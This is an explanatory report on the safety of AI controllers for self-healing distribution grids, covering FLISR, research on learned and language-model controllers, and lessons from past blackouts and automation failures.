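# Assuring the safety of AI that detects and repairs power-grid faults without human approval

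## How a self-healing grid works and where people still decide

A self-healing grid is an electricity network that detects a fault, disconnects the damaged section and restores power to the remaining customers by operating switches automatically. Utilities have run such systems on written rules for more than a decade. Researchers now want AI to make some of the decisions, and in some designs no person would approve each one. To judge whether this is safe, one needs to know how the grid responds to a fault and how much of that response already happens without human approval.

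### From the power station to the street

Power stations feed the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. Near towns, substations lower the voltage and pass the power to distribution networks, the local lines that deliver it to customers. In *Case Study*, Smith, Dean and colleagues (2024) place a level called subtransmission between the two, commonly at 34.5 to 138 kilovolts. Distribution lines run from about 4 to 34.5 kilovolts.

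Transmission networks are meshed, so power reaches a substation by several paths at once, and when one line drops out, its flow moves immediately to the others. Engineers often build distribution networks as a mesh too, but run them radially, leaving certain switches open so that each customer has only one path to a source. A line leaving a distribution substation is called a feeder, and a normally open switch between two feeders is called a tie switch. Radial operation keeps protection simple and makes faults easier to find, while the open tie switches hold in reserve the alternative routes that self-healing distribution depends on.

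A fault is an abnormal electrical path, such as a short circuit or a fallen line. The current through it can be many times the normal load, enough to melt conductors, start a fire or kill someone. A protection relay measures current or voltage and, when the reading crosses a preset limit, trips a circuit breaker (a switch strong enough to interrupt fault current) within a fraction of a second. Many faults on overhead lines clear once the power goes off, for example because a branch falls away. Breakers on these lines, and the pole-mounted versions called reclosers, therefore pause and then close again to test the line. Two to four attempts are typical, according to Apostolov's *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems*. If they all fail, the device locks out and stays open, and the fault counts as permanent.

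Control rooms monitor the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects switch positions, currents and voltages and sends out commands. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*). Because the measurements have gaps and errors, software reconciles them with a network model, which is a software copy of the grid's lines, switches, ratings and settings. The result is a state estimate, the best available estimate of voltages and flows. Distribution operators can usually see and control less, because their networks have fewer sensors and fewer remote-controlled devices.

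Transmission operators also plan for contingencies, which are possible losses of a line, generator or other element. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive any single contingency. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, carry 70 each. Neither is overloaded, but losing one would put 140 megawatts on the other, so the operator must limit the pair to 100 megawatts in total to meet the rule. The rule is meant to prevent a cascade, in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises what remains and causes further disconnections. Many large blackouts have spread this way.

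### FLISR on one feeder

The core of a self-healing distribution grid is an automatic sequence called fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). For example, feeder A might have three sections in a row, drawing 150, 100 and 200 amperes (A). Remote-controlled switches separate the sections, and a breaker at the substation protects the whole feeder. A tie switch at the far end connects feeder A to feeder B, which carries 350 A and is rated for 600 A.

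A tree brings down the line in the middle section. The substation breaker trips and locks out, and all 450 A of load loses power, although 350 A of it is connected to undamaged line.

The software first has to find the fault. Switches and breakers on modern feeders carry fault indicators, which set a flag when a short-circuit current passes through them. On a radial feeder that current comes from one side only, so only the devices between the substation and the fault set their flags. Here the breaker and the first switch have set their flags and the second switch has not, so the fault must lie between the two switches.

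| Step | Switching | Load supplied on A's sections | Load on feeder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | None | 150, 100, 200 A | 350 A |
| Protection | Breaker A trips | 0, 0, 0 A | 350 A |
| Isolation | Switches on both sides of the middle section open | 0, 0, 0 A | 350 A |
| First restoration | Breaker A recloses | 150, 0, 0 A | 350 A |
| Second restoration | Tie switch closes | 150, 0, 200 A | 550 A |

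Customers on the middle section wait for a repair crew. Everyone else has power again, and feeder B has 50 A to spare. After the repair, the software or an operator switches both feeders back to their normal arrangement.

That 50 A margin is an estimate, because the 200 A is what the last section drew before the fault, and it may draw more when the power returns. If feeder B had started at 450 A, the transfer would have taken it to 650 A, above its rating, and put its own customers at risk. Errors in locating the fault can do more damage. If the indicator on the first switch had failed, the flags would have pointed to the first section. The software would then have isolated that section and closed the tie to supply the other two, sending power from feeder B into the fallen line. Feeder B's breaker would have tripped, spreading the outage to a healthy feeder.

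The sequence can take less than a minute. Smith and colleagues, from a utility in Huntsville, Alabama, an army base it supplies and the equipment maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, logged a simulated run without AI for the base's 46-kilovolt network. The breaker tripped at zero, reclosed at 10 seconds, then tripped again and locked out at 15. The software deliberately waited 10 seconds for protection to finish, located the fault, worked out a plan and began switching at 28 seconds. The breakers on both sides of the fault opened at 34 seconds, and closures at 37 and 38 seconds restored the load. The log marks the job complete at 51 seconds.

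The speed of FLISR depends on where its logic runs. Apostolov describes schemes with no communications, in which each recloser works from the voltage and current at its own terminals. The tie recloser waits perhaps 30 to 60 seconds and then closes; if it has closed onto the fault, the next device along trips. Devices that exchange messages directly can finish in under 200 milliseconds. A central system takes 10 to 60 seconds or more because it gathers data from the whole network and calculates the power flow before it sends a command. Purely local logic cannot check that feeder B will end up at 550 A rather than 650 A, so engineers have to check this when they design the scheme.

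### Automation that already acts without approval

FLISR is one of several layers of automation on a modern grid. The speeds below are typical orders of magnitude, and individual schemes vary.

| Layer | What sets it off | What it does | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Current or voltage beyond a preset limit | Trips a breaker | A fraction of a second |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency or voltage below a set level | Disconnects blocks of customers | Under a second to several seconds |
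| Remedial action scheme | A predetermined condition, such as the loss of a particular line | Trips generation or load, or takes another set action | A fraction of a second to minutes |
| FLISR | Lockout after a permanent fault | Isolates the fault and re-supplies other sections | Under a second to about a minute |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency or power exchange drifting from schedule | Raises or lowers generator output | New signals every few seconds, with effect over minutes |

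In most of these layers, no person approves each action, and the fastest act too quickly for anyone to do so. Instead, people decide in advance how the equipment will respond when a given condition occurs. An engineer chooses the relay setting, and a planning team decides which generator a remedial action scheme will trip, under reliability standards written for such schemes. The logic can be complicated or wrong, but a reviewer can read it, list its triggers and test them one at a time.

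Three terms are usually used to describe the human role. With a person *in the loop*, the system proposes each action and a person approves it before it happens. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A system is *out of the loop* when it acts without a person approving each action, whether or not anyone supervises, so on-the-loop operation is the supervised form of out-of-the-loop operation. Supervision counts only if the person has time to intervene, and an operator cannot intervene in a switching sequence that lasts 200 milliseconds.

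Utilities have made different choices about human approval at the FLISR layer. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers five utilities. CenterPoint Energy in Houston required an operator to validate each plan. Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran FLISR fully automatically, and NSTAR in Massachusetts moved to full automation during its project. An automatic sequence typically took less than a minute, while one that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more.

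The same source has the most widely quoted figures on what FLISR achieves. The figures are now old and cover 266 operations between April 2013 and March 2014. Compared with estimates of what would have happened without FLISR, about 270,000 fewer customers lost supply for more than five minutes, and customers went without power for about 38 million fewer minutes. The reductions per event were up to 45% in customers interrupted and up to 51% in customer minutes without power.

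The comparison between automatic and validated operation bears more directly on the case for removing the approval step. Automatic switching cut the number of customers interrupted by about 55%, and validated switching by about 35%. The gap was much smaller for customer minutes of interruption, at 53% against 47%. This is probably partly because only outages of more than five minutes counted as interruptions. Validation takes roughly five minutes, so waiting for an operator's approval can cause a whole feeder section to be counted as interrupted while adding only a few minutes without power. The utilities also differed in their feeders and equipment, and the two modes were not assigned at random. Removing the operator's approval from FLISR seems to have improved reliability, though by less than the difference in customers interrupted suggests.

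### What AI changes

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Researchers have added learned components at several points in the self-healing sequence and given them different amounts of authority over the switches.

Fault location is the most modest of these. Fault indicators only narrow a fault down to the stretch of line between two devices, and on feeders with many branches, several locations remain possible. *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults* (2025) reviews a large literature that applies AI to detecting a fault, identifying its type and estimating its position. These programs don't operate switches, but a learned component does more than advise if an automatic system acts on its output. If automatic FLISR acts on a wrong location, the effect is the same as that of the dead sensor on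 feeder A.

Reinforcement learning goes further and produces the switching decisions themselves. A program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its mapping from grid conditions to actions) to collect more. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025), the reward for each step has the form

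$$r = \alpha G - \beta L - \lambda V$$

Here G is the additional load restored in that step, weighted by importance; L is the power lost in the lines, as a share of a fixed generation cap of 2,400 kilowatts; and V is the total size of any violations of the electrical limits. The weights α, β and λ set how much each term matters. The formula penalizes violations but does not forbid them. Ignoring line losses, an action that overloads a line still earns a positive reward whenever αG exceeds λV. A larger λ makes this rarer in training but does not guarantee how the policy will act in situations absent from its training.

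*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (Amani, Ardali and Kargarian, 2026) describes a program that assigns repair crews after a storm. Before the program can act, a feasibility mask removes actions that would break power-flow limits or switching rules.

The newest approach uses language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, as agents that plan a series of steps and call other software to carry them out. For grid work, that software is mainly a solver, which calculates the voltages and power flows for a given arrangement of switches, generators and loads. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early example built at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A user types a request, one agent plans the work, and others find the cheapest generator schedule that respects the grid's limits or simulate the loss of each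 line in turn. The design requires every reported number to come from a solver's stored output. GridMind analyses standard test networks and gives advice, but it does not control any equipment.

All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested completed the scheduling task on a 118-bus network (a bus is a connection point), but their results differed in the contingency study. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models returned the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one line on that list with another and reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to compare with, and they suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the others missed. If all six models ran the same calculation, then the other five did miss the worst contingency. Otherwise, the models gave the solver different problems. A solver can guarantee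 the arithmetic, but the language model still chooses what to calculate and how to rank the results.

In a sample session printed in the same paper, the solver reported success even though total generation was 3,868 megawatts and load was 4,242, a gap of almost 9%. The agent flagged the gap and suggested that it was probably a reporting mismatch worth checking. In a planning study, an engineer can follow that up, but an automatic controller would need a rule for what to do until the gap is explained.

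*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to controlling a grid. A language model receives a network with voltage violations, overloaded lines or disconnected buses and plans a remedy. It is instructed to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut customers' load last. A second agent applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network, and a third checks the result and reverses the changes if they have not helped. Four of the six models tested resolved every scenario, including one with 29 simultaneous violations. The two smallest had success rates of 63% and 44%. The weaker of them hardly ever cut load, which may be why it failed where nothing else would work. Average solution times ranged from under 6 seconds to over 16.

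These results do not transfer easily to a control room. One of the permitted actions is to place a battery at a bus, which takes a utility months. Zhang and colleagues compared language models with one another and left comparison with conventional optimisers to future work. They call the system an exploration and say it is not ready for production.

*Grid-Orch* (2026) applies the same pattern to distribution-grid simulation, and *Grid-Mind* (2026), which is unrelated to GridMind, applies it to studies of whether a new generator or load can connect. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) turns the pattern into a design rule. The language model interprets, plans and explains, a trusted tool computes, and a number reaches the operator only after an explicit check. The rule keeps invented numbers out of the agent's report, but it doesn't ensure that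 the agent finds an action that works. The paper's own agent for contingency problems cut the total number of violations by 52.3% but repaired only 17 of 39 cases.

For FLISR itself, the most direct test so far is a benchmark from October 2026. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, gave five language models 800 simulated faults, already isolated, and had them restore supply from reports that were sometimes sparse, stale or wrong. Their main measure is regret,

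$$R = \frac{C - C^*}{C^0 - C^*}$$

where C is the cost of the outage under the model's actions (energy not supplied over four hours, weighted by type of customer), C* is the cost of the best plan that a search could find, and C⁰ is the cost of doing nothing. Zero matches the best plan, and one is no better than leaving the switches alone.

Every model had a median regret of zero, so it matched the best plan in at least half of its runs. But the best model had a regret of 0.81 or more in one run in twenty. With noisy reports, its regret averaged 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of conventional FLISR. The models also proposed between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe actions per run, which a separate program blocked. All five were small open-weight models, well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and a stronger model might close the gap with FLISR. On the present evidence, a utility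 that replaced working FLISR with one of these agents would get worse restoration on average and occasional severe failures.

### What AI does on working grids in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators and utilities use AI mostly to forecast and to set priorities. The fullest first-hand account is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) by ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. A tool to detect pricing anomalies was still in development. ERCOT lists language models only as potential tools to support operators, for example by recommending load shedding in an emergency. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model does. Other barriers it lists include incomplete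 and scattered data, staff without machine-learning training, and security rules that limit cloud computing.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. Headlines in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* also report that a South Carolina utility is turning to Google for forecasting and that an Oregon utility is investing in flexible demand for data centres. Regulators have begun to examine utilities' use of AI, and Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports their view that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

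Larger claims need to be judged by the evidence behind them. Santamaria (2026), in *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, writes that the first utilities to adopt AI-powered planning are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. Santamaria heads the energy and utilities business at Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to utilities, and the claim concerns planning, in which software does not operate switches. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding is for development and does not yet show how the tools perform in service. Choi and colleagues, who present eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms, themselves treat rigorous testing and human oversight as conditions for using such tools.

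None of these accounts describes a learned controller that switches live grid equipment without a person's approval, though one may exist, since utilities do not publish everything they run. The automatic switching that the Department of Energy documented on real feeders followed programmed FLISR logic, and some utilities were cautious even about that. Huntsville's rule-based scheme first issued reports without acting, then isolated faults without restoring supply. Fully autonomous operation was still to come when Smith and colleagues wrote their account.

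## Learning from past failures of automated grid operation

Safety engineers usually start with a hazard list, which sets out the ways a system could cause harm and the events that would lead to it. For a controller that switches grid equipment without human approval, much of that list can come from past failures. Relays, written rules, badly maintained software and people caused the failures below, and as far as the published investigations show, none involved AI in control of the grid. They are still relevant because a learned controller would operate the same lines, beside the same devices and often with the same data.

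### Devices that protect themselves and cause a cascade

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, found a combination of causes rather than a single root cause. The collapse centred on a chain reaction in which generators disconnected as protection against high voltage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for those that remained.

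The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, and a surplus raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the surplus, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the network for this purpose. When a generator trips while absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises.

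By 12:32 that day, Spain had little margin left. In the previous half hour, power had swung back and forth across the European grid, and operators had calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), so they absorbed less reactive power just as the voltage began to climb.

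At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. In total, 2,010 MW was lost in about 20 seconds. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

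Automatic load shedding operated as designed in both countries but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. In this case, high voltage was causing generators to disconnect. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

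The trip settings left almost no margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set below even that threshold, and some tripped with no delay, so a brief spike was enough to disconnect them. High voltage can wreck equipment, so a plant's owner has good reason to disconnect early, but the grid as a whole needed plants to stay connected.

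Testing a new controller by itself would therefore miss this hazard. The test has to include neighbouring devices with their actual settings, which may differ from those the rules require, and cover voltage as well as overloads and frequency. The controller's fallback needs the same testing, because disconnecting equipment whenever conditions look abnormal may be safe on one feeder but dangerous if controllers on a thousand feeders do it.

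The blackout is also some of the best evidence for automation. At 12:32 operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. They switched reactors by hand, and the voltage rose out of control before they could decide and act. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors.

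A simple switch that connects a reactor above a set voltage would satisfy that recommendation, so the finding supports automation but gives no particular support to learned controllers. The voltage that day fell and then rose sharply, and an automatic scheme that responded to every swing could have added to the disturbance. Any automatic switching scheme, even a simple one, therefore needs a limit on how often it can reverse itself.

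### Protection that acts wrongly or not at all

In Spain, most of the equipment worked as its owners had set it to. In a misoperation, by contrast, a protection system acts when it should not, acts too slowly, or fails to act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's transmission grid, collects data on misoperations. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The number of misoperations was the lowest in five years.

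Regional figures are similar. The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western part of the continent, lists 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) gives a rate of 6.0% for 2025, up from 4.6% the year before. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of close to 6% for the Midwest in 2024 and a similar projected rate for 2025.

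The 5.6% misoperation rate greatly overstates how often relays fail to clear a fault properly, because it also counts false trips when there was no fault. These have historically made up about half of the misoperations in the north-eastern region. The rate's denominator, the number of relay operations, also depends heavily on the weather. In a calm year there are fewer faults, so relays operate less often and the rate goes up even if the equipment is no worse. Only six of the 53 western misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, and WECC considered even that number unusually high. Those six matter most because the fault stays on the system until more distant protection clears it, which usually disconnects more of the network.

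Most of the causes are ordinary. Wrong settings caused 17 of the 53 western cases, relay failures caused 11, and errors that staff left behind after working on the equipment caused 10. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, attributes 39% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to human performance and 44% to equipment. The remaining 17% had unknown or other causes. The human errors included test switches left open, wiring mistakes and settings loaded into the wrong relay.

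Misoperations appear far more often in large events than in routine ones. NERC's event reports for 2024 include 60 transmission events, of which 34 (57%) involved a misoperation, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. A misoperation tends to disconnect extra equipment, which makes an incident more likely to be serious enough to report, so these figures do not show that misoperations caused more than half of the events. In Texas, misoperations contributed to only one categorised event in 2025.

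These statistics are of little use for judging FLISR, because they cover only the transmission grid and FLISR works on local distribution. No comparable public count seems to exist for feeders. Anyone who wants to show that a learned controller is at least as reliable as the automation it replaces will probably have to get the baseline from the utility's own logs.

A controller can also create a protection failure without touching a relay, simply by changing the network around it. Take the earlier example, in which feeder B picks up the last section of feeder A. Suppose that the voltage between each conductor and earth is 7,200 volts, and that a fault at the far end of feeder B normally meets an impedance (the total opposition to current) of 6 ohms. The fault current is

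$$I = \frac{7200}{6} = 1200 \text{ A}$$

The relay trips at 800 A, well above the feeder's 600 A rating and below the 1,200 A that a fault at the original far end would draw. Closing the tie switch makes the line longer, so a fault at the new far end draws only 720 A through 10 ohms and the relay doesn't trip. Every line was within its rating when the controller made the transfer, and the switching would have passed a check on overloads and voltages.

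For every grid arrangement the controller can create, someone has to confirm that protection will still detect a fault at the end of every line and that the device nearest the fault will trip first. The controller also needs to handle protection that has already malfunctioned. A breaker that tripped falsely looks much like one that cleared a fault, and when a breaker fails to open, a section that the software would otherwise treat as dead stays live.

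### Many devices with one shared response

The Iberian generators disconnected one after another. But a single disturbance can disconnect many devices almost at once if they all respond to it in the same way, even when their protection works perfectly. This has happened on a growing scale with data centres in northern Virginia.

On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The breakers at each end cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, then tried to reclose. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt produced another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment.

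Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel when the grid voltage dips. After one short dip, the battery systems usually return the load to the grid. Some sites also count dips and, typically after three within a minute, transfer to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours. Reclosing and dip counting are both reasonable precautions, but together they caused one failed arrester to disconnect about as much load as a large power station supplies.

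NERC published its review in January 2025 and advised utilities to consider this kind of load when they configure reclosing. On 22 July 2026, the same part of Virginia had another loss of load, more than twice as large. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, the transmission grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states. The presentation includes a preliminary log from Dominion, the local utility, in which the timing of the reclosing attempts matches that of 2024 almost to the second.

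| Reclosing attempt | July 2024, seconds after first fault | July 2026, seconds after first fault |
|---|---|---|
| First, both ends of the line | 0.5 | Less than 1 |
| Second, one end | 15.9 | 16 |
| Second, other end | 21.3 | 21 |
| Third, one end | 76.2 | 76 |
| Third, other end | 81.7 | 81 |

Dominion logged the first 2,970 MW of lost load 24 seconds after the first fault, and another 1,099 MW at 91 seconds. PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first wave leaving the lines lightly loaded. Dominion's preliminary conclusion is that the reclosing caused the transfers. The records do not establish the cause, since PJM's own load data show almost the whole drop by 07:56:45, nearly a minute before the second wave in Dominion's log. Neither company has shown that dip counting was responsible this time, although the timing suggests it may have been.

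The grid coped with the loss of load. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz against a normal 60, capacitor banks tripped automatically to bring the voltage down, and operators switched in reactors. PJM restored its balance within nine minutes, and customers returned their load within 30. The trend is more worrying. The American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's 2026 reliability report mentions two data-centre load reductions of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW. Generators can behave similarly. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* analyses four events in which wind, solar or battery plants, which connect through power electronics, dropped more than 500 MW after a fault.

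The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered NERC to file initial binding standards for these loads by 31 December 2026, but the central requirement, how deep a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting, is not expected until 2027. In a draft alert included in *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), NERC asks planners to identify contingencies in which customers disconnect themselves and to add them to their studies. Utilities must report their progress but need not take these actions.

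A self-healing controller's own switching disturbs the grid. Each time it recloses a line that is still faulted, every nearby customer sees another voltage dip. One more reclosing than a human operator would have tried might restore a few hundred homes but cause a thousand megawatts of load to disconnect. The controller's network model therefore has to include how customers react to voltage dips. An N-1 study that removed the Virginia line but assumed the data centres stayed connected would show no problem.

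Copies of the same controller can also cause a failure by acting at the same time. If a utility installs one trained policy on 500 feeders and each copy responds to a voltage dip by transferring 5 MW, a single dip that reaches all of them moves 2,500 MW. Because the copies share the same training, they are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A limit on each feeder doesn't prevent this, so the utility needs to cap how much the whole fleet can switch at once and stagger the delays so that the effects of the first actions show before other copies act.

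### Software that leaves operators blind

On 14 August 2003, a series of failures that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force found that a software failure had kept the operators who could have stopped the problem from seeing it. At 14:14, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working without any sign that it had. Operators relied on alarms to learn of trouble, so they took the silence to mean that there was none.

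Between 15:05 and 15:41, three important 345 kV lines, none of them overloaded, sagged into trees and tripped. The regional coordinator might have noticed, but its state estimator had not produced reliable results since about midday. An analyst had fixed the bad data behind the estimator's first failure, then forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on. Neighbouring utilities phoned FirstEnergy to report odd conditions, but its operators had nothing on their screens to confirm the reports. Shortly before 16:06, a relay on another 345 kV line measured high current and low voltage, a combination that resembles a distant short circuit, and tripped the line. The cascade that followed was largely over within about seven minutes.

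This problem is not limited to old software. On 13 November 2025, about 250,000 customers in and around Wyoming lost power for up to nine and a half hours after a planned switching operation. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) describes how an operator can check for danger and wrongly find none.

The utility PacifiCorp wanted to take one 500 kV line out of service for work on other equipment. A delay in getting staff to a substation pushed the job from the morning to midday, and wind generation rose in the meantime. Normally, if the line was lost, a remedial action scheme would have tripped wind farms to protect the parallel route. Before switching, PacifiCorp raised the scheme's setpoint, as it usually did, to avoid tripping wind farms by accident. The operators also checked their real-time contingency analysis, which repeatedly simulates the loss of each important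 element, and it showed no violations. They did not know that its alarms had never been enabled or that wrong parameters were masking the results.

They opened the line at 12:43. Its power shifted to the remaining 500 kV line, where the voltage collapsed to 138 kV, and protection tripped that line within 0.4 seconds. Within six seconds, part of the region had separated from the rest of the western grid and lost power. More than 4,800 MW of generation was lost. The remedial action scheme did not act because its setpoint had been raised.

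Earlier warning signs included persistent faults in the contingency analysis, which staff had worked around for so long that operators no longer trusted its results for that area. The organisations involved had also made different assumptions about the remedial action scheme in their network models. A learned controller connected to these tools would have received the same reassuring results and, unlike the operators, might have treated them as reliable.

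Complete failures of control-room software are easier to notice and fairly common. NERC recorded 42 significant events involving these systems in 2024, and 27 of them were a complete loss of monitoring or control. None led to customers losing power. The causes included an expired software licence for the link between two control centres and a misconfigured clock. From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes and availability was 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of downtime a year. That is a good record for software that assists human operators, but a controller that acts without them needs a defined response to these outages.

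Ohio and Wyoming have a more specific lesson, which is that "no violations" can mean either that the grid is secure or that the check is not working. Before a controller acts on such a result, it should confirm that the analysis has just run, on current data and with its alarms enabled. A useful further test is to feed in a known violation at regular intervals and see whether the analysis reports it. The controller also needs to know whether other automatic schemes are armed, since an action that is safe with a remedial action scheme behind it may be unsafe without one. (Measurements that are present but false are a separate problem.)

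This is urgent because operators may not have time to intervene. In Ohio, nearly two hours passed between the alarm failure and the start of the uncontrollable cascade, long enough for a well-informed operator to shed load, but in Wyoming there was no time for manual action.

### Restoration that endangers people

Re-energizing a power line at the wrong moment can kill someone directly, unlike a blackout, which harms people indirectly. Self-healing systems differ most from other grid automation in this hazard, because their purpose is to restore power.

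In the simplest case, a line has fallen and FLISR isolates the wrong section, as with the failed fault indicator on feeder A. FLISR can then energise the fallen line, and protection may not disconnect it. A conductor lying on dry soil or asphalt can draw so little current that the relay cannot distinguish the fault from ordinary load, so the line stays live with no alarm.

Automatic reclosing routinely re-energises a line without confirming that the fault has cleared. In the July 2026 event in Virginia, a conductor had pulled out of its fitting at a tower, and the breakers sent power back into the damaged line five times, as designed. Fault current reached 28,800 A. Dominion also found that one data centre had fed current into the fault from its own side. A line can stay live after the utility opens its breakers if a customer's generator, battery or solar panels can still energise it.

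Line workers face the same danger because their job takes them to broken lines. Under utilities' safety procedures, crews isolate and earth the line, and the control room tags the relevant switches to forbid anyone from closing them. For some kinds of work on live lines, US workplace rules also require the employer to disable automatic reclosing where the equipment permits. The tags protect crews only if the switching system leaves tagged switches open. In the Wyoming restoration, which people directed, operators sometimes energised equipment across a boundary without first telling the neighbouring operator. WECC and NERC do not report injuries from this, but tags and phone calls are meant to prevent such lapses.

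In fire weather, a reclosing attempt that would be harmless on a wet day can throw sparks into dry grass. After the bushfires of February 2009 in Victoria, Australia, in which a fire that began at a failed power line killed 119 people, a royal commission recommended switching off automatic reclosing on single-wire rural lines for the six weeks of greatest risk each year. On larger rural feeders, it recommended at most one reclosing attempt on days of total fire ban. In California, Pacific Gas and Electric began in 2021 to set lines in areas at high risk of fire to trip much faster, and its crews patrol a line before restoring power. As a result, customers have more frequent and longer outages. Both policies deliberately give up some of the reliability that self-healing is meant to provide in order to reduce the risk of fire.

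There is little public data on injuries. The reliability statistics count relays, megawatts and customers, and they leave out the local feeders where most people come near a power line. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a FLISR scheme injuring someone. That is weak evidence of safety, since an accident report may record only that a line was live, not why. An assessor should ask the utility for its own records of near misses, including every time automation energized, or tried to energize, a line that was damaged or under repair.

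Pressure to restore power quickly already causes mistakes when people are in charge. ReliabilityFirst describes a common tendency to re-energise equipment after a trip without a thorough diagnosis, which leads to repeat misoperations. Training can build the same tendency into a learned controller. The restoration reward quoted in the previous section has no term for a person near the line, and adding one would penalise re-energising the line in that case but not forbid it. Tags, reports of fallen lines and fire restrictions need to block re-energising absolutely. If the controller cannot read them, it should leave the switch open.

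### A working hazard list

The table turns these events into requirements, each with a test that an assessor can ask to see. It is a starting point, because new types of failure can occur. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind, and the defence plans that failed there had been designed for an earlier type of emergency. Learned controllers will also fail in ways that no relay has. In an early example from the FLARE benchmark, language models proposed unsafe switching, though so far only in simulation. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) lists the use of AI in protection systems among the activities of NERC's protection working group, but there is not yet an operating record to learn from.

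| Hazard | Requirement on the controller | Test to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby devices disconnect in a chain | Keep voltage and frequency within the trip settings that neighbours really use | Simulate its actions with recorded settings, including incorrect ones, during a rapid voltage rise |
| Switching leaves a fault undetectable | Use only arrangements in which protection still works | Calculate the smallest fault current at the end of every line in each permitted arrangement |
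| Protection trips falsely or fails to trip | Do not assume that an open breaker means a cleared fault, or that a trip command opened the breaker | Inject false trips, stuck breakers and slow trips |
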